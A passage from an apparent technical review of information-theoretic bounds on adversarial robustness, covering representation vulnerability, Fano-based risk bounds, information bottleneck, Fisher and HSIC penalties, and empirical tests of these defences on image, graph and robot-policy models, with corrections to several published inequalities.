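| Every input towards +1 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 62.1% | 18.8% | 0.957 bits |
| Each class towards the other | 69.1% | 30.9% | 50% | 30.9% | 1 bit |

The ordinary risk is 0.159 and the adversarial risk is 0.309, a gap of 0.150. The representation vulnerability (RV) is 1 − 0.957 ≈ 0.043 bits. The attack that causes the most errors doesn't reduce mutual information, because the errors in the two classes balance and both outputs stay equally common. An attack that instead minimizes mutual information raises the error rate by only 3 percentage points.

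### The two-sided bound

RV and the gap are nevertheless related, because both depend on how many inputs lie close to the boundary. Let c be the share of inputs that cross the boundary when the attacker pushes everything towards +1. Before the push, half of the outputs were +1, so

RV = 1 − H₂(1/2 − c),

where H₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, in bits. The inputs that cross come from a strip just below the boundary, and they are of two kinds.

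- Some belong to class −1, so the encoder had placed them on the correct side. By symmetry, they make up exactly half of the gap, since the error-causing attack carries these inputs across along with their mirror images in class +1. In the example they are 7.5% of all inputs.
- The others belong to class +1 and were already on the wrong side. They lie further from the mean of their own class than the first kind do from theirs, so there are at most as many of them. In the example they are 4.6%.

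Hence c lies between gap/2 and gap. Since H₂ rises steadily between 0 and 1/2, the theorem follows:

1 − H₂(1/2 − gap/2) ≤ RV ≤ 1 − H₂(1/2 − gap).

In the example, c is 0.121 and the theorem gives 0.016 ≤ 0.043 ≤ 0.066. The upper bound applies to gaps of at most 1/2. For larger gaps, the only upper limit on RV is 1 bit.

Zhu and colleagues print the two bounds in the wrong order, in both the preprint and the conference version. With the example's numbers, their inequality becomes 0.066 ≤ 0.043 ≤ 0.016, which is false. In their proof, they calculate the share of inputs on each side correctly but drop a factor of 1/2 when they insert it into the formula for RV (equation A.1). This explains the printed lower bound but not the upper one. Xu and colleagues, who prove a version for one-bit features of graphs, give the bounds in the correct order.

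The qualitative conclusions of Zhu and colleagues still hold after the correction. In this model, a low RV guarantees a small gap for the better of the two classifiers, and a high RV rules out a small gap. But the guarantee is weaker than in the printed version, because the largest possible gap for small values of RV is twice as large.

### Why a small RV allows a sizeable gap

The entropy curve is flat at its peak, so a small imbalance between the two outputs costs very little information. For small c,

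RV ≈ (2 / ln 2) · c² ≈ 2.9c².

A gap of a given size therefore costs between about 0.7 and 2.9 times its square in bits. If every gap shrinks by a factor of ten, RV shrinks by a factor of about a hundred. Turned round, the theorem gives the largest gap that a given RV allows:

| RV | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 0.37 |
| 0.01 bits | 0.12 |
| 0.0001 bits | 0.012 |

Some features come very close to these limits. If the class means lie 4 standard deviations from the boundary and the attacker can shift inputs by 2.81 standard deviations, almost no input is on the wrong side before the attack, so c is almost exactly half of the gap. The gap is 0.117 and RV is 0.0099 bits. A developer who relied on RV would need to estimate it to well within a hundredth of a bit to tell this feature from one with no gap.

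A feature with a larger RV also does not necessarily have a larger gap. For example, if inputs have three independent coordinates, the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5, and the encoder outputs the sign of one coordinate, then each of the three possible features carries 1 bit about the input.

| Coordinate | Class means | Standard deviation | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk | Gap | RV (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
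| x₁ | ±1 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.150 | 0.043 |
| x₂ | ±0.75 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.018 |
| x₃ | 0 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

The sign of x₂ has less than half the RV of the sign of x₁. Its gap is slightly larger, but it is still the better feature because its adversarial risk is about half as high. The sign of x₃ has by far the lowest RV because x₃ is spread so widely that the attacker can push few inputs across the boundary. But x₃ is noise, so its sign is worthless for predicting the label. A feature can therefore have high mutual information and a low RV without being useful for a given label.

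For a feature like x₃, which is unrelated to the label, RV equals the upper bound because as many inputs near the boundary are on the wrong side as on the right one. Xu and colleagues give an exact formula of this kind for a model in which the numbers attached to each node are pure noise, so the encoder's one-bit output does no better than chance.

### Other distributions and larger features

Zhu and colleagues say they could not prove the link between RV and the gap for arbitrary distributions, so they turned to experiments on image classifiers. For one-bit features, the theorem's lower bound on RV does extend beyond Gaussian data, as long as both outputs are equally common. The gap is the fraction of inputs that are correctly classified but that the attacker can push across the boundary. At least half of these inputs start on the same side, so pushing them across shifts the balance of outputs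 by at least gap/2, and the lower bound follows as before. The upper bound can fail. If every input near the boundary is already on the wrong side, an attack causes no new errors but can still destroy information, so the gap is zero and RV is positive.

The lower bound can also fail badly when one output is more common than the other. Suppose 80% of inputs lie at 0.1 and 10% at 5, all with label +1, and the remaining 10% lie at −5 with label −1. The sign of x gives the correct label for every input. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can push the inputs at 0.1 below zero, which gives a gap of 0.8. The outputs start with a 90–10 split, with an entropy of 0.469 bits. Pushing some of these inputs across zero makes the split more even and raises the entropy, and pushing all of them across gives a 10–90 split with the original entropy. No attack lowers the mutual information, so RV is zero. A classifier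 that always outputs +1 would be wrong only 10% of the time under attack, but the theorem excludes constant classifiers.

When features have more than one bit, the same RV can allow different minimum adversarial risks depending on the label, even if all inputs are equally likely. In the earlier example with the values 0, 1, 10 and 11, the encoder that returns its input unchanged has an RV of 1 bit. If the label records whether x exceeds 5, a classifier on these features can have an adversarial risk of zero. If the label records whether x is odd, the attacker can merge each odd number with an even one, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 50%.

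## The lower bound on downstream adversarial risk

The Gaussian result covers only one-bit features and two classes. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for any encoder, any input distribution and any number of classes, but it works in one direction only: it can rule out robust classifiers, never guarantee one. Write I_min for the worst-case mutual information, which is I(X; g(X)) minus the representation vulnerability, and K for the number of classes. If all K labels are equally likely, every downstream classifier h satisfies

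AdvRisk_ε(h∘g) ≥ 1 − ( I_min + log 2 ) / log K.

The lower bound does not depend on the classifier h. With 100 classes and I_min = 1 nat, for instance, it is 1 − 1.69/4.61, so every classifier on those features has an adversarial risk of at least 63%.

### The proof

Take any shifted input X′ in the ∞-Wasserstein ball, and let Z′ = g(X′) be its features. X′ is never further than ε from X, so whenever h(Z′) differs from the true label Y, the classifier is wrong at some point within the budget. Hence

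AdvRisk_ε(h∘g) ≥ Pr[ h(Z′) ≠ Y ].

Zhu and colleagues prove the stronger statement that the adversarial risk equals the largest such error rate over all shifts. Equality holds only if the shift may depend on the label. Suppose an input at 0 is equally likely to have either label, the classifier outputs the sign of x, and the attacker can move the input by 1. An attacker who knows the label can always cause an error, but a rule that moves every such input the same way causes one only half the time. In the proof of the theorem itself, Zhu and colleagues assume that the shifted input depends on the label only through the original input, which excludes attackers who use the label. The theorem still holds, because it requires only the inequality above. The data-processing step requires only that Z′ depends on the label only through X′, which is true of every shift because g receives only X′.

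The prediction h(Z′) is a guess at Y, so Fano's inequality applies to it:

Pr[ h(Z′) ≠ Y ] ≥ 1 − ( I(Y; h(Z′)) + log 2 ) / log K.

(Zhu and colleagues print a minus sign before log 2 when they state Fano's inequality, but use the correct sign in the proof.) The data-processing inequality then replaces information about the label by information about the input:

I(Y; h(Z′)) ≤ I(Y; Z′) ≤ I(X′; Z′).

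This argument holds for every shift in the ball, so the attacker can choose one that brings I(X′; Z′) down to I_min, or as close to it as any shift can, which proves the theorem. Zhu and colleagues add that a similar argument works for the other Wasserstein distances, which limit an average displacement. For those distances, the result bounds the worst error rate under such distribution shifts, not adversarial risk.

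### When the bound is informative

The bound is vacuous for every two-class task and every encoder because the proof uses the simple form of Fano's inequality. With two classes, the right-hand side is −I_min/log 2, which is never positive.

With K > 2 classes, the bound is positive only if I_min is below log(K/2), which is log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats for ten classes, 3.91 for 100 and 6.21 for 1,000. A discrete feature with five equally likely values has an entropy of 1.61 nats, so on a ten-class task the bound excludes nothing unless the attacker can reduce the entropy of the features across the whole dataset below that value.

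The bound is also loose at the other extreme, where the attacker can destroy all the information. With 1,000 classes, it allows an accuracy of 10%, although guessing gives 0.1%.

Zhu and colleagues extend the argument to single neurons. The information in a layer is at most the sum of the information in its neurons, so if one shift leaves little information in each neuron, it leaves little in the layer. Because the sum grows quickly with the number of neurons, the argument gives a positive bound for a layer of 64 neurons and ten classes only if the average neuron keeps less than 0.025 nats under the attack.

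### The sharper form of Fano's inequality

Much of this looseness comes from the simple form of Fano's inequality, which replaces the term H₂(P) by its maximum, log 2, as *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024) explains. That costs little when the error rate is near 50% and a lot when it is near 0 or 1. The sharper, general form that Scarlett and Cevher give keeps the term, and nothing else in the proof has to change. The adversarial risk is then at least the smallest r for which

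log K − I_min ≤ H₂(r) + r · log(K − 1).

For ten classes, the two versions allow the following accuracies under attack.

| Worst-case information (nats) | Highest accuracy, simple form | Highest accuracy, sharper form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| 1.0 | 73.5% | 68.9% |
| 1.5 | 95.2% | 83.7% |
| 1.61 | 100% | 86.5% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 95.1% |
| 2.30 | 100% | 100% |

The sharper form also gives a useful bound for two classes, as long as the worst-case information is below log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit. If that information is 0.1 nats, the adversarial risk is at least 28%. When the labels are not equally likely, H(Y) replaces log K.

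Other variants of Fano's inequality could extend the theorem to downstream tasks with numerical outputs. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) bounds the probability that an estimate lies within a given distance of the true value, and *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) derives lower bounds on the average loss in the worst cases. Both would improve only the Fano step, not the data-processing step, where the proof usually loses more.

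### Stable information about something else

Zhu and colleagues call high worst-case mutual information a necessary condition for a robust classifier. Under the sharper form of the bound, with ten equally likely classes, an adversarial risk of 10% requires at least 1.76 nats, and a risk of zero requires at least log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Above 2.30 nats, the condition does not rule out any level of adversarial risk.

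The condition is not sufficient, because the surviving information may be unrelated to the label, like the sign of the noise coordinate x₃ in the Gaussian example. Suppose every photograph in a ten-class dataset has a grey border whose brightness is one of 16 values, from 0 to 255 in steps of 17, chosen at random and independently of the subject. The encoder outputs whichever of the 16 values is nearest to the border's brightness. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot change the output, since the halfway point between neighbouring values is 8.5/255 away. The features carry log 16 ≈ 2.77 nats with or without an attack, so the representation vulnerability is zero, but every classifier built on them is wrong 90% of the time.

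Zhang and colleagues overlook this when they restate the theorem, writing that a smaller representation vulnerability implies a smaller lower bound on adversarial risk, "which means better adversarial robustness". A smaller lower bound permits a lower risk but does not guarantee one. In the border example, the risk is as high as guessing allows even though the bound is at its minimum.

### Replacing input information by label information

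The loosest step in the proof is usually I(Y; Z′) ≤ I(X′; Z′). The left side cannot exceed log K, whereas the right side grows with all the information the features preserve about the input. Suppose the encoder in the border example also outputs a code for the class, and the attacker can set this code to any value. Accuracy on clean images is then 100%. The attacker gives every image the same code, so Z′ carries no information about the label and the lowest possible adversarial risk is 90%. The border still contributes 2.77 nats to I(X′; Z′), so even the sharper form gives a bound of zero.

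Stopping the chain one step earlier, at the smallest I(Y; Z′) over all shifts, gives exactly 90% in this example. It would also give the missing converse, at least when the inputs and features take finitely many values. By the minimax theorem, some randomized classifier can do as well against every shift as the best classifier designed for the worst shift. The best guess at a label is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. So if no shift, including those that depend on the label, leaves more than 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Y, some randomized classifier has an adversarial risk of at most 5%. Always choosing that classifier's likelier answer gives a deterministic classifier with at most twice the risk. No such guarantee can follow from I(X′; Z′), as the border shows.

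Estimating I(Y; Z′) requires labels, so the maker of a public encoder would have to repeat the estimate for each task. The estimation is easier in one respect, because the cross-entropy of any classifier trained on the shifted features is an upper bound on H(Y|Z′). But using this upper bound makes the estimate of I(Y; Z′) too low, so the resulting "lower bound" on risk may be too high to be valid.

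Finding the worst shift is also difficult, because fooling one fixed classifier is not enough. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* discusses a defence that alters the gradients participants share during training so that a fixed classifier can no longer infer a private attribute from them. This does not necessarily reduce the mutual information between the gradients and the attribute, and probably increases it, so a classifier retrained on the altered gradients might recover the attribute.

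A compromise without labels is to measure what the attacked features reveal about the original input. *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022) uses the chain rule to split the information in attacked features into two parts:

I(X′; Z′) = I(X; Z′) + I(X′; Z′ | X).

The last term is information about the perturbation alone. If the attacker does not use the label, this term does not help predict it, and the proof still holds with I(X; Z′) in place of I(X′; Z′). The gain can be large. In the earlier example with 80% of inputs at 0.1 and the rest at 5 and −5, no attack lowered I(X′; Z′) below 0.469 bits, although the attacker could change the output for 80% of inputs. If the attacker tosses a coin for each input at 0.1 and pushes it below zero on heads, I(X; Z′) falls to 0.2 bits. The border would still count in full because it carries information about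 the original image.

### Graphs

Xu and colleagues apply the theorem to graphs unchanged, since its proof does not require the input to be an image. They tested node classification on two citation networks, Cora with seven classes and Citeseer with six, and on Polblogs, a network of political blogs with two. The number of classes again limits what the theorem can establish. In its simple form, the bound is informative only below 1.25 nats for Cora and 1.10 nats for Citeseer, and it is never informative for Polblogs.

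Their encoder, trained to keep information while limiting its vulnerability, had the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets, but the margins were small. On Polblogs it classified 82.7% of nodes correctly, compared with 81.6% for the best alternative. The standard deviation across ten runs was 2.2 points. The general theorem cannot explain the advantage on Polblogs.

### Robustness and privacy together

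Zhang and colleagues train an encoder to meet three aims: its features should survive attacks, stay useful for unknown tasks, and hide a private attribute u, such as a person's gender. They replace each mutual information in the theorem by its value conditional on u and set the number of classes to two, which gives

AdvRisk ≥ ( RV(g|u) − I(X; Z|u) ) / log 2.

The numerator is minus the worst-case conditional information, so the right-hand side is never positive. Adversarial risk is never negative, so the inequality always holds and tells us nothing about the risk. It is the paper's only result that links representation vulnerability to adversarial risk for the two-class tasks in its experiments.

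The same paper does use the sharper form of Fano's inequality to bound how accurately anyone can infer the private attribute from the features, but a later simplification loosens the bound. When the features contain no information about an attribute that splits people evenly, the exact inequality limits an attacker to 50% accuracy, but the simplified formula allows 80.7%.

A separate theorem of theirs concerns the trade-off between robustness and privacy and involves no mutual information. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups, u = 0 and u = 1, in how often the label is 1. Let A measure how well an adversary can tell the groups apart from attacked features, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. With R as the largest length of a feature vector and C as the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the printed result is

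AdvRisk ≥ Δ − 2R · C · A.

If the label depends strongly on the private attribute, features that hide the attribute must also hide much of the label. The idea is sound, but the inequality is wrong as printed because the proof adds the two groups' risks and treats the sum as the overall risk. Suppose the label equals the private attribute, the groups are equally common and the encoder is constant. Then Δ = 1 and A = 0, so the formula gives a lower bound of 100% on the risk, yet a classifier that always outputs 1 is wrong only half the time. The inequality holds for the sum of the two groups' risks, so one of the groups must have an adversarial risk of at least half the right-hand side.

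In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, the task was to detect grey hair while hiding gender. As they raised the weight on privacy in training from 0 to 0.9, the accuracy of gender inference fell from 81% to 57% (guessing gives 50%). Robust accuracy fell from 87% to 71%, which they take as confirmation of the trade-off. But they also reduced the weight on robustness from 0.5 to 0.05 over the same range, so some of the loss in robust accuracy may reflect weaker training for robustness.

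### Robot policies

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, proves a bound for vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It uses the data-processing inequality but not Fano's, and it limits amounts of information instead of error rates. Let A* be an expert's action, A the model's action on the clean observation X, and Ã its action on the attacked observation X̃ = X + δ. Tai defines capability as I(A*; A) and robustness as I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ), where the subtraction is meant to penalize models that copy the perturbation into their actions. The theorem is

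capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃).

The proof bounds the two terms separately. Capability cannot exceed H(A*), because no variable can carry more information about A* than A* contains. Robustness cannot exceed I(X; X̃), because each action depends only on its own observation. Adding these limits does not create a trade-off between capability and robustness, despite the paper's title. Both terms reach their limits at once in Tai's own example of a tight case, where the correct action is the observation itself, the model outputs what it observes, and the perturbation is independent noise.

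The limits are also far from what real models reach. Tai tested OpenVLA-7B on LIBERO, a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks. With a budget of 8/255, capability and robustness together averaged 7.8 nats, against a limit of 3,927. Replacing the observations in the theorem with the features of the model's image encoder reduced the gap to between 76 and 138 nats. Tai found no violations of the inequality in 308 tests, but with gaps this large even very poor estimates would satisfy it.

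This measure of robustness has the same weakness as I(X′; Z′). If one fixed perturbation made the robot reverse every movement, A would still determine Ã exactly, and the score would be as high as if the attack had no effect. The measurements also give some reason for concern, because the average score rose from 1.24 nats at a budget of 2/255 to 1.30 at 16/255, even though Tai cites earlier work in which an attack with the larger budget cut the model's success rate from 95% to under 5%.

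## Whether features that keep less information are more robust

The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues favours encoders that keep a lot of information under attack. An older idea points the other way. Most of the detail in a photograph has nothing to do with its label, and an attacker can exploit any detail that influences the classifier, so a robust encoder should discard as much as it can. The formal version of this idea is the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, describe it as a search for an encoder, possibly a random one, that maximizes

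I(Z;Y) − β · I(X;Z).

The score is the information that the features carry about the label, called relevance, minus β times the information they keep about the input, called complexity. Suppose the input X and the label Y are fair coin tosses that agree 90% of the time, and the feature Z copies X but flips it with probability q. With q = 0, Z carries 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about Y. With q = 0.1, it carries 0.53 bits about X and 0.32 about Y. The noisier copy scores higher when β exceeds about 0.45.

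The two recommendations conflict less than they seem. If all classes are equally likely, an encoder that outputs only the correct class, even under attack, keeps just enough information for the sharper form of the lower bound to allow zero adversarial risk. Compression also limits representation vulnerability, which cannot exceed I(X; g(X)). It remains an open question whether an encoder that has to discard information will discard the part that attackers can change.

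### A loss function for the bottleneck

Mutual information is hard to compute for real networks, so developers minimize a bound instead. Alemi and colleagues introduced the best-known one in 2017, the variational information bottleneck (VIB). Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, give its loss as

E[ −log q(y|z) ] + β · E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) ].

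The encoder's output distribution is p(z|x), usually a Gaussian whose mean and spread a network computes from x. The classifier is q(y|z), and q(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard normal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The first term is the cross-entropy, and lowering it raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y). The second term is β times the sum of I(X;Z) and the divergence of the features' overall distribution from q(z), so lowering it lowers an upper bound on the complexity I(X;Z).

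For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). A precise feature with m = 2 and s = 0.1 has a divergence of 3.8 nats, and raising s to 1 reduces it to 2. The loss therefore favours noisy features with means near zero, unless precision improves accuracy enough to offset the larger divergence. A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), uses a separate reference distribution for each class. It penalizes only I(X;Z|Y), the information the features carry about the input beyond its label.

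### An objective without a distance

None of these objectives contains a perturbation budget or a distance between inputs. In *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) point out that shrinking the data along one direction doesn't change the features the ordinary bottleneck extracts, even though an attacker then needs smaller changes in that direction.

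Suppose an input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same sign as the label. The size of x₁ is uniform between 0 and 10, and that of x₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. The sign of either coordinate carries 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, so the two signs have the same bottleneck score for every β. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 1 can flip the sign of x₂ for every input, but the sign of x₁ for only 10% of inputs.

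Korshunova and colleagues tested a similar problem in which x₂ matched the label only 90% of the time. The best one-bit feature was then the sign of x₁, so the bottleneck should have selected this robust feature. Their VIB classifier still relied partly on x₂, and shifting x₂ by 1 was enough to make it misclassify inputs. They suggest that the approximate objective or the training procedure may be responsible, but they did not establish the cause.

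### Penalizing Fisher information

Pensia and colleagues bring distance into the objective by adding a penalty on the Fisher information of the features,

Φ(Z|X) = E‖∇ₓ log p(Z|X)‖²,

which measures how quickly the distribution of the features changes as the input moves. Their robust information bottleneck minimizes

−I(Z;Y) + γ · I(X;Z) + β · Φ(Z|X).

In a second version, the squared error of the best prediction of Y replaces the two information terms.

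The penalty has a simple form if the features are the output of a network plus Gaussian noise, Z = g(X) + σN, where each coordinate of N has variance 1. Up to a constant, log p(z|x) is −‖z − g(x)‖²/2σ². Its gradient with respect to x is

J(x)ᵀ(z − g(x))/σ² = J(x)ᵀN/σ,

where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the features. The average squared length of J(x)ᵀN is the sum of the squared entries of J(x), written ‖J(x)‖²_F. Hence

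Φ(Z|X) = E‖J(X)‖²_F / σ².

Pensia and colleagues prove the linear case, in which J is a constant matrix and the penalty is the familiar one on squared weights.

Φ averages sensitivity over inputs, so it can be small even if the features are very sensitive on a few images. It also adds up the sensitivity in all directions, whereas an attacker uses the worst one. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) compares total sensitivity with sensitivity in the worst direction. A short perturbation of length ε in the worst direction changes the feature distribution by a divergence of about ε²λ₁/2, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ/σ². For random noise of the same length, the average eigenvalue replaces λ₁. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the worst direction can therefore produce up to 3,072 times the divergence of random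 noise. The sum of the eigenvalues is never below λ₁, so a small Φ limits sensitivity in the worst direction on average over inputs. Pensia and colleagues state that the divergence equals ε²Φ/2 in every direction, but their proof supports only an upper bound.

All these results hold only as ε shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose inputs of class +1 lie uniformly between 1 and 2, and those of class −1 between −2 and −1. The encoder outputs 1 above 0.95 and −1 below 0.9, with a smooth rise in between. Its Jacobian is zero at every input, so Φ is zero for any σ. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can still give 40% of class +1 inputs the features of class −1. If the rise were at zero instead, no attack of this size would succeed.

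Pensia and colleagues show that adding Gaussian noise of small variance δ to the input reduces its mutual information with the features by about δΦ/2, where Φ is the Fisher information. Φ thus measures how quickly information is lost under weak random noise, while representation vulnerability measures the loss under the worst shift of a fixed size. They also prove that, for a given input distribution, a low Φ limits how large I(X;Z) can be.

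A feature with low Fisher information can still carry more information about the input than a fragile one. For example, if Z = aX + N, where X is Gaussian with standard deviation s and N is independent standard Gaussian noise, then the Fisher information is Φ = a² and the mutual information is I(X;Z) = ½ ln(1 + a²s²). With a = 0.1 and s = 100, Φ is 0.01 and the feature carries 2.3 nats. With a = 10 and s = 0.1, Φ is 100 and the feature carries 0.35 nats. The first feature records X more coarsely but carries more information because X varies much more.

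Pensia and colleagues prove that rescaling Z does not change Φ, because the noise is rescaled along with the signal. An ordinary network has no noise, so somebody must choose σ. If σ stays fixed, dividing g by 100 reduces Φ by a factor of 10,000.

In one example, the class centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with variances of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The most accurate linear classifier relies mainly on the second coordinate, and is right for 99% of clean inputs and 58% of inputs under an attack of Euclidean length 1. As the penalty grows, the weights become equal, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs to 91% but raises accuracy under the attack to 65%.

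The evidence from neural networks is weaker. Pensia and colleagues tested small multilayer networks on MNIST using FGSM attacks with ε = 0.1. Without the penalty, accuracy under attack was 2.6%. A moderate penalty improved this, but a large one made it worse. Accuracy under PGD was lower but followed the same relative trend, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks defeated the classifier.

### Testing bottleneck models with stronger attacks

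Fischer and Alemi reported in 2020 that conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) models could withstand PGD attacks better than adversarially trained models without losing clean accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, tested whether this result was due to gradient obfuscation, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead an attack to them.

Korshunova and colleagues found that some VIB models scored above the chance level of 10% on MNIST under FGSM with ε = 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guess under the strongest attack, and FGSM must have missed adversarial examples. They then reduced ε to 0.2 and ran PGD for 40 steps from more and more random starting points, and accuracy fell to zero. With ε = 0.1 and enough restarts, the VIB models were less robust than an undefended network.

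On CIFAR-10, a single 20-step PGD run made some undefended networks look more robust than an adversarially trained network with a published robust accuracy of 45.8%. Korshunova and colleagues then combined three stronger attacks at ε = 8/255. Two were versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, each run for 100 steps with five restarts. The third, MultiTargeted, targets the wrong classes in turn and ran for 200 steps with ten restarts. Every undefended network's accuracy fell to 0%. The best CEB model kept 15.8%, but results varied widely between random seeds, and the combined attack may still have missed some adversarial examples.

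Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models. They call their own experiments inconclusive on whether these models are more robust than an undefended network. The bottleneck loss never penalizes misclassifying a perturbed image, so training can put the decision boundary close to the data.

### Kernel-based penalties

Another approach replaces mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is easier to calculate. For a batch of n images, one table lists how similar each pair of inputs is, and a second does the same for their features, using a kernel such as a Gaussian function of the distance. Both tables are centred so that every row and column averages zero. HSIC is then the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by (n − 1)². It is high when similar images tend to have similar features.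 With a fixed-width kernel, however, shrinking all the features makes every pair look alike and drives HSIC towards zero, so it fails the rescaling test.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, add two terms per layer to the usual loss, one that penalizes HSIC between the input and the layer's features and one that rewards HSIC between the label and those features. They report that this method, HBaR, improves robustness with or without adversarial training.

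Their theorem gives limited support to the idea that features that keep less information are more robust. For Gaussian inputs, it bounds the average change in the classifier's output by a multiple of ε · HSIC(X,Z), plus a remainder that is negligible only for small ε. The bound holds for any perturbation within the budget, but only when the same perturbation is applied to every input. A real attacker chooses a different perturbation for each image, which can do far more damage.

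In *IB-RAR*, Xu, Perin and Picek (2023) tested the terms of a similar loss separately on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. They attacked the network using PGD with ten steps and ε = 8/255. The full method also masks out the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
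| Cross-entropy only | 89.99% | 0.10% |
| With penalty on dependence on the input | 41.69% | 0.16% |
| With reward for dependence on the label | 91.50% | 0.06% |
| With both terms | 92.03% | 12.39% |
| With both terms and the mask | 91.50% | 35.86% |

Used alone, the penalty on dependence on the input halved clean accuracy and added almost no robustness. On a ResNet-18, the same penalty gave exactly 10% accuracy with and without an attack, the same as a network that always outputs one class. The full method had an even lower accuracy under attack, 5.37%.

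Even the 35.86% accuracy on VGG16 overstates the model's robustness. When Xu and colleagues let the attacker maximize the whole training loss instead of only the cross-entropy, accuracy fell to 15.38%. With 100 steps, it was 22.64%. A longer search should normally reduce accuracy at least as much, so probably neither attack found the worst case. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that bottleneck methods without adversarial training cannot match adversarial training.

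### What adversarial training removes

If keeping less information makes features more robust, adversarially trained networks should keep less information about their inputs. Terzi and colleagues argue that they do, measuring information as Fisher information. They also define "effective information" as the information about the input that remains in the features after adding noise to the network's weights, with most of the noise in the weights that matter least for the task. In their approximate formula, effective information falls when the features' Fisher information falls, so adversarial training should reduce it too.

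Yet the features of adversarially trained networks are almost invertible. Adjusting random noise until its features match those of a photograph produces an image that resembles the photograph, even for kinds of images the network never saw in training. Terzi and colleagues note that I(X;Z) is infinite if a noiseless encoder is exactly invertible and its inputs are continuous. Adversarial training can therefore reduce Fisher information without reducing mutual information.

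Linear probes provide further evidence that adversarial training discards a particular kind of detail. Terzi and colleagues found that adversarially trained encoders gave better clean accuracy on new tasks that differed enough from the original one, and that the advantage grew with the difference. On the original task, adversarial training lowered accuracy. This pattern would be surprising if adversarial training removed everything irrelevant to the original labels.

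### Counting joint information separately

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) redefines complexity. Its measure penalizes information about correct predictions that is available from one input feature alone, or from all the others without it. It doesn't penalize synergy, the information available only when all the features are combined. For example, the exclusive-or of two random bits is 1 when the bits differ. Neither bit alone reveals anything about the result, but together they determine it, so the ordinary complexity is 1 bit and the new one is zero.

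Westphal and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST under FGSM attacks of different strengths. Their complexity measure fell during training under weak attacks and stayed high under the strongest, while the ordinary measure barely differed between attacks. But the strongest attack had ε = 1.0, which is enough to turn black into white on the usual pixel scale. It largely prevented the network from learning, so the complexity measure may have tracked failed training more than vulnerability. Synergy also does not imply robustness, since changing either input bit always changes the exclusive-or.

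### Privacy defences that reduce robustness

Privacy research also tests whether features that keep less information are more robust. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Several defences aim to make the features depend less on the input. MID penalizes mutual information, BiDO uses the same kind of HSIC terms as HBaR, and TL-DMI limits how many of the network's parameters the private images can influence.

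*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) measures both leakage and adversarial robustness. The table shows its results for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. Leakage is the share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to the right person, and HSIC is averaged over four layers.

| Defence | Leakage | HSIC with the input | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 |
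|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 72.4 | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| MID | 39.1% | 69.7 | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 73.7 | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 72.4 | 91.1% | 0.0% |

All three defences reduced both leakage and robustness. Across 18 models, Torp and colleagues predicted leakage from clean accuracy and from robust accuracy at three perturbation budgets. A linear model had an R² of 0.93, and a model that keeps predictions between 0 and 1 scored 0.95 on a comparable measure. Clean accuracy added little to the prediction. With four predictors and only 18 models, though, some of the close fit may be overfitting. The result also covers only very small perturbations. Because every model's accuracy was at or near 0% at 8/255, the study used budgets of at most 0.0025, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

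The study also is not evidence that removing information makes networks fragile, because the defences mostly did not reduce the measured HSIC. When Torp and colleagues retuned BiDO so that its average HSIC fell to about 21, leakage rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%.

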